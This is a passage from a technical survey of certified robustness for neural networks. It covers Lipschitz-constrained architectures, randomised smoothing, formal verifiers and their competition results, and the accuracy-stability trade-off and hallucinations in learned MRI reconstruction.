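After an ordinary gradient step, an orthogonal matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal. Many earlier methods recomputed every orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at each step, for instance by inverting a matrix, which takes a lot of computation for large layers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A with $A^\top = -A$, which the method approximates by I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. In the plane, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed this way stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. Since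 100,000 such errors could add up to 1%, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

The other parts of the network must not stretch distances either. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the picture's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It takes the absolute value of some coordinates instead of using ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The design leaves out attention, the central operation of transformers, for which there is no simple Lipschitz bound.

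### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on four photograph datasets. The radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy among the earlier networks for each row.

| Data set | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
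| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from using larger networks. The LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 in the table has 512 million parameters, compared with 68 million for the best earlier network. When both have about 65 million parameters and train only on the original photographs, LipNeXt leads 71.2% to 70.6% at the smallest radius. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters leads by half a percentage point over a network with 86 million parameters that also trained on computer-generated images.

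The certified networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. An ordinary vision transformer classifies about 80% of ImageNet correctly, while LipNeXt reaches 57%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for the larger radius, and it classifies 41% of unaltered pictures correctly.

The radii are very small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change a single pixel value by 36 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture, it changes each by about two thirds of a step, which is close to the rounding error of the file format. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a step, and even a perturbation of length 1 changes each by about two thirds of a step.

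### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing yields a certificate without any special architecture. Take any classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses with the highest probability. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has a probability of at least p > ½ at x, then g gives the same answer at every input within a distance of

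$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the region of inputs that f assigns to class y. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ may lower the probability of landing in this region. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all regions with initial probability p, the one that loses the most is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. This half-space extends Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations beyond x in the direction of δ. After a move of length r, it extends Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ standard deviations beyond the new centre. As long as this number is positive, class y keeps a probability above ½ and remains the prediction.

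Noise with σ = 0.5 is heavy, since the whole brightness range is 1, and f usually has to be trained on noisy pictures to stay accurate. On a CIFAR picture the noise vector is about 28 long, but the certified radius is only 1.16 because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions and its typical size along any one of them is 0.5.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so one runs f on many noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence limit for p. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius rises to 1.9, and doubling that would take some 500 trillion copies. The certificate therefore holds only with the chosen confidence. It also applies only to the averaged classifier g, and f itself may have adversarial examples right next to x.

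Smoothing still does better on large pictures. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of the ImageNet test pictures they tried at radius 1, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026. But LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per picture, and its certificate involves no sampling error.

### Exact verification

A verifier examines a network with the weights that training produced. It takes a set of inputs and a property of the output, and then either proves the property for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. Consider the tent, 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), and the property that its output is at least ½ for all x between 0.3 and 0.7. On this range the first neuron simply returns x. A counterexample would consist of numbers x and h with

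$$0.3 \le x \le 0.7, \qquad h = \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12), \qquad 2x - 4h < \tfrac12 .$$

Everything here is linear except the condition on h, which requires either h = 0 and x ≤ ½, or h = x − ½ and x ≥ ½.

The verifier first computes bounds. Since 2x is at least 0.6 and h is at most 0.2, the output is at least 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. This bound is too weak to prove the property, because it combines the smallest x with the largest h, which never occur together. Splitting into the two cases proves the property, since the output is then either 2x or 2 − 2x, and both are at least 0.6.

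A better bound makes the split unnecessary. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the graph of h lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so h ≤ ½(x − 0.3). The output is therefore at least 2x − 2(x − 0.3) = 0.6. Leading tools pass linear bounds like this through all the layers. When the result is too weak, they split the problem into cases, for example by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. If k neurons could have inputs of either sign, there may be up to 2^k cases, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

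Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can see the difficulty by translating logic puzzles into networks. Let inputs between 0 and 1 stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

$$1 - \max(0,\; c - a - b),$$

which is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for the other seven combinations. To exclude fractional inputs, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. An input that brings every condition to 1 and every one of these extra terms to 0 is a solution of the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

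The theorem concerns the worst case, but particular instances may be easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools decided, within the time limit, all 100 networks built from puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known test case for verifiers. Its designers had calculated the right advice for a fine grid of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and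 strong turns to the left and right, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. The property covers infinitely many combinations of the five inputs, so no finite number of tests could establish it.

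Their original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds, three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. For each failure, the tools returned a concrete situation that engineers can examine, in which the network violates the property.

A proof for ACAS Xu covers a single piece of advice. Whether a series of them keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move. Some verifiers, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can include a model of this motion.

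### What the competition results are worth

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, each a set of related tasks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or 94%. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

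| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text-safety classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

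The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the tasks for the vision transformers allow every pixel value to change by one brightness step. The overall share of tasks solved also overstates what the tools can do. The text-safety networks are tiny and account for almost a third of the tasks, the teams vote on which benchmarks belong to the regular track, and many teams tune their tools to those benchmarks. Comparing this share with the one from 2025 would not measure progress, because the tasks change from year to year. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress.

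Even the best tool leaves some cases undecided on networks trained for certification. One benchmark uses six such image classifiers. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. For one network, 14% of the pictures remained undecided. He used these results to choose 60 tasks of varying difficulty, and α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them in the competition.

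Verifiers can themselves be faulty. The competition's organisers counted wrong results and missing or invalid counterexamples together, and eight of the 13 tools had at least one. Agate had 955, mainly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner had one, in a benchmark with counterexamples hidden to catch faulty verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

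These counts cannot include every false proof. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool refutes it. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and reports a property as true if it finds none. Its developer describes these reports as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 115 verified ACAS Xu properties. ACT received full marks for 200 claimed proofs on the vision transformers, while the winner received credit for 123. ACT had been much weaker than the winner on most other image benchmarks. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs that others can check.

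Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the network that runs may behave differently from the one in the proof near the boundary of a property. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly violated the limits. One tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. The new rules require the input to meet the limits exactly.

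### The law of robustness

Does stability require large networks? Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a partial answer in 2021 in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose that a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples with d input values each, and that the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. If it fits them more closely than the noise level, meaning that it has memorised part of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

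$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A network can often fit n labels with about n parameters, but it needs about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, to fit them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels to these images with a network of 1.65 million parameters, which would therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

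The proof resembles the union bound behind the generalisation bounds. Its main assumption, isoperimetry, is that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. This holds, for instance, when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. To fit the noise, a function must correlate with it, which is hard if the function barely varies. For any one function fixed in advance, the probability that it correlates enough is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If functions that differ negligibly are counted as one, an architecture with p parameters represents about $e^{p}$ functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

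The theorem assumes label noise and applies only to networks that fit the data better than the noise level, so it does not cover data sets with clean labels or training that stops early. It also bounds the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while adversarial perturbations depend on the slope near actual data.

Isoperimetry is doubtful for photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke suggested replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. Yihan Wu, Heng Huang and Hongyang Zhang showed in 2023 that a lower bound of order √(n/p) still holds for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. Because it lacks the factor d, this bound does not rule out smooth fits by networks with about as many parameters as examples.

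The law is also only a necessary condition. In 2023, Simone Bombari, Shayan Kiyani and Marco Mondelli found that networks trained only in their last layer remain unstable however many parameters they have. They also proved that, with certain activations, networks in the linearised regime, where the weights hardly move during training, are stable at about the size the law requires. Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard showed in 2022 that extra parameters can reduce robustness on new data after adversarial training.

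Enlarging LipNeXt also had mixed results. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. For some problems, enlarging the training set does not help either, because every accurate network of a fixed architecture is unstable, as a later section explains.

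### What a norm ball leaves out

Most certificates cover a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of x. Many harmless changes fall far outside it. Brightening a CIFAR picture by ten steps out of 255 moves it by 2.2, fifteen times the radius of 36/255. Moving the camera slightly or turning the object can change the pixel values even more, which is why Mallat measured deformations by their gradient.

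Verifiers can handle other sets of inputs if someone describes them. One benchmark in the competition covers small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Its proposers recorded the smallest and largest value of each pixel during the movement, and the verifier has to check every combination of values within these limits. Of 100 tasks, the best tools proved 93 and refuted six. Most combinations of pixel values match no camera position, so the refutations do not show that the camera could cause an error.

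The text-safety benchmark has a similar weakness. To build it, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but another rewording of the same sentence may lie outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

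A norm ball can also contain inputs that should get a different answer. Suppose a spot of five by five pixels on a grey-scale scan is brighter than its surroundings by a tenth of the full range. Adding the spot moves the scan by only 0.5. If a network has a certified radius of 1 on the scan without the spot, it must give the same diagnosis with and without the spot, so if the spot is a tumour, one of the two diagnoses must be wrong.

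## Accuracy against stability in medical image reconstruction

A network that detects tumours can only use the scan it receives, and software computes that scan from the scanner's indirect measurements. When there are few measurements, the scan may omit a real tumour or show one that is not there. Recovering an object from indirect and incomplete measurements is called an inverse problem.

### Many images fit one scan

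A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures Fourier coefficients, the strengths and phases of the waves that add up to the image. Collecting them is slow, and patients breathe and move in the meantime. A faster scan measures only some of them. Its data are

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where x is the true image, e is noise, and the matrix A computes the Fourier transform and keeps the measured coefficients. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. If the scanner measures a quarter of the coefficients, it supplies 16,384 equations, which leaves 49,152 independent ways to alter the image without altering the noise-free data at all. These alterations form the null space, or kernel, of A.

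Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures their sum, which is 1. The images (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit. To choose among them, a reconstruction method needs some idea of what images usually look like. Compressed sensing, the standard approach before deep learning, prefers images with few nonzero wavelet coefficients or few jumps in brightness. It looks for the image that minimises

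$$\tfrac12\,|Ax - y|^2 + \lambda R(x),$$

where R penalises images that are not sparse in this sense. As Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, explain, many learned methods keep this scheme but replace R with a network. They alternate between two steps, one that moves the image closer to agreement with the data and one in which a network makes it look more like the training images. If the first pixel was the bright one in every training image, such a method will return (1, 0). For a patient whose true image is (0, 1), this answer fits the data perfectly and is completely wrong.

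Compressed sensing combined with several receiver coils speeds up filming of the beating heart, because it needs only a half to a third as many measurements. With one learned method, scans took 0.9 minutes on average instead of 3.0, and image quality was only half a point lower on a five-point scale.

### Deriving the trade-off

Let Ψ be any reconstruction method, with or without a network. Take two images x and x′ at a distance D from each other whose noise-free measurements differ by only η. Suppose that Ψ recovers both to within ε. By the triangle inequality,

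$$D \le |x - \Psi(Ax)| + |\Psi(Ax) - \Psi(Ax')| + |\Psi(Ax') - x'| \le 2\varepsilon + L\eta,$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of Ψ. Therefore

$$L \ge \frac{D - 2\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

For D = 1, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is at least 80, so a change of 0.01 in the measurements can move the reconstruction by 0.8.

The inequality also limits how accurate a stable method can be. Solving it for ε shows that a method with Lipschitz constant 10 has an error of at least 0.45 on one of these two images. If their measurements are identical (η = 0), every method has an error of at least 0.5 on one of the images.

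Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this bound in *The troublesome kernel* and show that the instability persists throughout a small ball of measurements around Ax. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture. Requiring the reconstruction to fit the data does not prevent the instability, because a method that recovers both images perfectly already meets this requirement.

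A large Lipschitz constant is not always a fault. If the noise is always smaller than η/2, no measurement of x can be mistaken for a measurement of x′, and a good method should react strongly to the small difference between them. A large constant becomes a problem when the noise is large enough to make that mistake possible.

### How a detail appears or disappears

Let x be an image of a healthy brain and x′ an image of the same brain with a tumour. If noise happens to add Ax′ − Ax to the measurements of the healthy brain, the data are exactly those of the brain with the tumour. A method that recovers x′ from these data will show a tumour that does not exist, and a method that recovers x will miss a real tumour if the opposite noise is added to the measurements of the brain that has one.

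Gottschling and colleagues constructed such a case. They drew a tumour of norm 0.4 that consisted mostly of high frequencies, while the simulated scanner measured mainly low ones, so the tumour changed the measurements by only 0.0056. They trained a network to recover the image with and without the tumour. A network that did this perfectly would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 72. Small perturbations made the trained network add the tumour in one case and remove it in the other. A compressed sensing method failed to show the tumour even when it was present.

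A false detail can also arise when the method is accurate on just one image. Suppose the method returns x′ from the measurements Ax′ with any added noise up to size ν. If Ax lies within ν of Ax′, the method also returns x′ from the noise-free measurements of x. The peer-reviewed version of *The Troublesome Kernel* describes this as the wrongful transfer of details from one image to another and says that standard training may encourage it. Training rewards accuracy on every example, including pairs with nearly identical measurements.

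It is harder to say how often this happens. Since the harmful measurements fill a ball, random noise has a nonzero chance of landing in it, and Gottschling and colleagues conclude that instabilities are not rare events. But their main theorem does not give the ball's size, and random noise is extremely unlikely to land in a small ball in thousands of dimensions. In a more informative experiment, they added 100 random noise vectors to a heart image, one at a time, and picked the one that caused the worst artefact, a false dark area. This shows that ordinary noise can cause an artefact in that network, but not how often it does so in scanners in use.

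### The experiments of 2019

The theory followed an experiment in which Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT). Their paper, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), appeared in a journal in 2020 and caused a long argument.

They looked for three kinds of instability. To test for sensitivity to tiny perturbations, they used an algorithm to search for a barely visible change to the image or the measurements that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. To test whether small structures survive, they inserted playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into the images. Finally, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which ought to improve the result. A dash in the table means that the paper's main text describes no result.

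| Network | Training images | Tiny perturbations | Inserted symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI | severe artefacts | kept | design does not allow it |
| Deep MRI | heart MRI | severe artefacts | kept | better |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI | severe artefacts | partly degraded | no gain |
| DAGAN | brain MRI | – | badly blurred | worse |
| Med 50 | medical CT | severe artefacts, though only moderately unstable | – | worse |
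| Ell 50 | drawings of ellipses | – | all lost | worse |

Ell 50 was trained only on ellipses, and its reconstruction lost every symbol and letter. Deep MRI was not trained on symbols or letters either, but it preserved them all, even with fewer measurements than in training. However, it was highly sensitive to tiny perturbations. The smallest perturbation produced artefacts in its reconstruction that a doctor could not easily dismiss as physically impossible. AUTOMAP preserved an inserted heart symbol when the data were clean, but the symbol faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew.

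For comparison, Antun and colleagues applied the same perturbations to compressed sensing methods, with little effect. They concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods, but they did not rule out its use and suggested that large statistical tests might show the artefacts to be infrequent.

### The replies

The comparison was uneven, because the algorithm had searched for perturbations that damaged the networks but not for ones that damaged compressed sensing. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, searched for both kinds. They trained more than 25 networks on several problems, including MRI of real patients, and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a compressed sensing method that favours images with few jumps in brightness. In every setting, they found networks at least as robust as total variation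 to the worst noise their search could find. The networks were standard types with no special defences.

Genzel and colleagues attribute part of the earlier instability to training on noise-free measurements. Adding random noise to the training data, known as jittering, was an effective remedy in their experiments. Noise-free training cannot explain all the earlier results, since Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data contained noise. Genzel and colleagues also say they do not claim that every learned method is stable.

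Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, computed separate perturbations for four reconstruction methods: two trained networks, a compressed sensing method and an untrained network, which fits its weights to one scan at a time. They used ten knee images, with a quarter of the usual measurements, and found all four methods vulnerable. A perturbation designed for compressed sensing damaged it badly but only mildly affected the U-Net, one of the trained networks, and the reverse was also true.

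| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues | Darestani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods attacked | networks | networks and total variation | trained and untrained networks, compressed sensing |
| Perturbation added to | mostly the image | measurements | measurements |
| Size of perturbation | small, but not fixed in advance | at most a fixed norm | fixed share of the measurements' norm |
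| Damage judged by | inspecting the pictures | norm of the error | loss of image quality |

The replies weaken the claim that instability is unique to deep learning. But a failed attack does not prove that a reconstruction method is stable, just as it does not prove that a classifier is, so Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods.

These results are compatible with the trade-off, which applies only to a method that accurately recovers two images with nearly the same measurements. A robust network must be inaccurate on at least one image in each such pair, for example by leaving out a detail that the scanner barely registers. Testing with noise on ordinary images will not reveal this inaccuracy.

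Darestani and colleagues therefore also tested how well the methods recovered small details and handled changes in the data. On real scans, the trained networks recovered small signs of disease better than compressed sensing did. All the methods lost a similar amount of quality when they were trained or tuned on one collection of knee scans and then applied to another made with a different technique. This included compressed sensing, because engineers choose its settings, such as λ, on a particular data set.

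### The smallest error any method can promise

The amount of unavoidable false detail depends on the scan, not only on the method. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) consider the set of all realistic images that could have produced the data y with noise smaller than ν, which they call the feasible set. If the diameter of this set, meaning the largest distance between any two of its images, is d, then any single reconstruction is at least d/2 away from one of them. In the two-pixel example, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only realistic images, the diameter is 1.41 and no method can guarantee an error below 0.71.

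The answer (½, ½) achieves this minimum, but it is not a realistic image. A method that always returns a realistic image has to pick one of the possibilities. If it picks the wrong one, it hallucinates, meaning that it adds a realistic detail the patient does not have or leaves out one the patient does have. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method must hallucinate details of up to half the diameter if it returns a single realistic image that fits the data, or if it returns realistic images and hardly reacts to noise. Jittering makes a network more stable, so it does not protect against this kind of error.

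Researchers can estimate the diameter without knowing the true image by searching a large collection of images for those that fit the data and measuring the greatest distance between any two of them. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows, if the collection samples every kind of realistic image. A large estimate is therefore a reliable warning, but a small one does not prove safety, because the collection may lack images that fit the data and are further apart.

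Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain scan slices, simulating a scan eight times faster than normal, but found no pair whose measurements differed by less than the noise. They therefore made their own pairs by taking a detail from one scan, keeping only the part in the null space of A, and blending it into another scan. The new image produces almost the same measurements as the original, so a network cannot determine from them which of the two is correct.

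They added a cyst of the pineal gland to a healthy scan in this way. The result looked realistic, and a U-Net's reconstruction from its measurements showed no cyst. The same happened with blood vessels that they added or removed. The result was different for a larger mass, because much of it was visible in the measurements and the part in the null space no longer looked like the original. No method that fits the data could have produced that mass where there was none.

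They also replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in 2,000 scans, and kept 1,686 pairs after discarding unsuitable ones. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually well above the theoretical minimum but of the same order of magnitude. These experiments combined the coil images into one and kept about an eighth of the measurements. Fewer details should be ambiguous in clinical practice, where scanners use several coils and, according to Darestani and colleagues, halving the measurements is common. The researchers themselves judged by eye whether the altered scans looked realistic.

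### Evidence from clinics

All major manufacturers of MRI scanners now offer learned reconstruction. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 33 studies of the prostate. In one common type of scan, learned reconstruction cut scanning time to between 13% and 64% of the usual, and no study of faster scans found worse results on objective measures of image quality. Thirteen studies examined the score radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer. Most found good agreement between learned and conventional images, although one found significantly higher scores with learned reconstruction. Cancer-detection programs trained on conventional images did worse on images from learned reconstruction.

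This is encouraging evidence about average performance, but it is weak evidence about rare false details. For that common type of scan, the median study tested 46 people. If none of 46 people had a false detail in their images, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3% at 95% confidence. The reviewers also found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

The usual quality measures are also insensitive to errors confined to a few pixels. If a reconstruction of 320 × 320 pixels is wrong by half the brightness range on ten pixels, its root-mean-square error is only 0.5% of that range, yet those pixels may be the ones a radiologist needs. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition in reconstructing scans from few measurements, even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations, according to Iagaru and colleagues.

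They also quote a clinical test in which Hakim and colleagues used Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and in 95.7% of the image series it was at least as good as in the standard scan. However, 84.8% of the accelerated series contained new artefacts, and some important regions, such as the hippocampus and the brainstem, were less clearly outlined. In two patients, the new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Many artefacts do not look like anatomy, so the 84.8% is not a rate of hallucination. The accelerated and standard scans also differed in both scanning speed and reconstruction method, so the comparison does not show how many artefacts came from the network.

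Comparing such figures requires an agreed definition of hallucination. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose one intended for all kinds of medical device. They point out that computer methods in medicine have always made errors, but that people tend to call them hallucinations when the method has learned from data.

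### Reconstruction with guarantees

A guarantee is possible if the scanner can tell realistic images apart. Suppose there is a number c > 0 such that

$$|Ax - Ax'| \ge c\,|x - x'|$$

for every two realistic images, and that the noise is at most ν. Let x̂ be a reconstruction that is realistic and fits the data to within ν. Then Ax̂ and Ax are both within ν of y, so they differ by at most 2ν, and therefore

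$$|\hat x - x| \le \frac{2\nu}{c}.$$

For c = 0.5 and ν = 0.01, the error is at most 0.04. The trade-off is harmless here because the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1/c = 2. But if both images in Gottschling and colleagues' tumour example count as realistic, c is at most 0.014. The upper bound on the error is then at least 1.4, more than three times the norm of the tumour.

Compressed sensing theory includes proofs of such inequalities for sparse images and suitable measurements. For instance, the error of total-variation minimisation is at most a constant times the noise level if the image's brightness jumps in few places and A meets certain conditions. Real anatomy is only approximately sparse, which weakens the guarantee. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's FIRENETs are neural networks with stability guarantees under related conditions.

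The inequality does not involve sparsity, so the guarantee would also apply to a learned method, but its assumptions are hard to verify. Anyone who knows A can check whether a reconstruction fits the data, but nobody has a mathematical description of all realistic brain scans that could be used to calculate c or prove that an output is realistic. Even the noise level may be uncertain, as it was for the brain scans used by Iagaru and colleagues.

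*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) considers problems in which the inverse of the measurement process, restricted to a suitable set of objects, is close to a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. Such a network dampens the noise, and when there is a lot of noise, its answers can be very robust relative to the noise level. This assumption again rules out pairs of very different objects with nearly identical measurements.

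A weaker guarantee needs no description of realistic images. If a reconstruction fits the data to within ν, any false detail in it changes the measurements by at most 2ν, by the same argument as before. A doctor who suspects that a mass is an artefact could have a computer calculate its effect on the measurements. If the effect is larger than 2ν, the method cannot have added the mass to an otherwise correct image. If it is smaller, the scan alone cannot show whether the mass is real. Further measurements can, because they shrink the feasible set. For the two patients with suspicious temporal lobes, other images from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional ones, confirmed that there were no lesions.

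## Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

The scans in the last section lacked information that no software could restore. Suppose instead that we can measure every input as precisely as we like and have proved that a good network exists. There may still be no algorithm that can find it, even with unlimited time and memory. The difficulty comes from the way digital computers handle real numbers.

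### Computing with approximations

A computer cannot store most real numbers exactly. Even 1/3 has infinitely many binary digits. The standard model of computation with real numbers, which goes back to Alan Turing, therefore lets an algorithm request approximations. On its k-th request for an input x, it receives a fraction $q_k$ with

$$|x - q_k| \le 2^{-k}.$$

An algorithm computes a function f if, for every x and every requested accuracy 2^{−n}, it stops after finitely many steps and returns a number within 2^{−n} of f(x), whichever valid approximations of x it received. A function is computable if such an algorithm exists. For example, squaring a number between 0 and 1 is computable because squaring roughly doubles the error in x at most, so it is enough to know x to two more binary digits than the answer requires. A ReLU network is also computable if an algorithm can supply its weights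 to any accuracy.

No algorithm can compute the classifier that accepts x if x ≥ ½ and rejects it otherwise. If the input is exactly ½, the approximations may all be ½ too. To be correct, the algorithm must accept after some number k of requests. But the same k approximations are also valid for the input ½ − 2^{−k}, so the algorithm would wrongly accept that input as well. The same argument applies wherever a function jumps, so every computable function is continuous.

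An algorithm that decides whether a number is above or below ½ can avoid wrong answers by requesting better approximations until the side is clear, but it never stops if the number is exactly ½. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) prove that a classifier is computable exactly when, for each class, an algorithm can confirm in finite time that an input belongs to it. If the classes are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and every input lies in one of them, the algorithm only has to compare the input with 1.5. If the inputs fill a whole cube, only constant classifiers are computable. Adding a "none of the above" class to catch distorted or unfamiliar inputs usually brings the problem back, because it fills the gaps between the other classes.

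Boche and colleagues also state, too broadly, that no classifier is computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together. A counterexample is a classifier whose classes are the numbers between 0 and 1 and those between 1 and 2. The classes come arbitrarily close together near 1, but 1 itself is not a possible input, so an algorithm that compares the input with 1 always finishes and gives the right class.

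A neural network's scores vary continuously with the input. Jumps appear only in the final step, which picks the class with the highest score.

### How many correct digits training can deliver

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, examine how inexact input affects training. They consider three standard versions of compressed sensing for reconstructing images from measurements y = Ax + e. For each, a neural network that returns the minimising image always exists. The training algorithm is given arbitrarily precise approximations of the matrix A and the measurements, together with solutions calculated from these approximate data.

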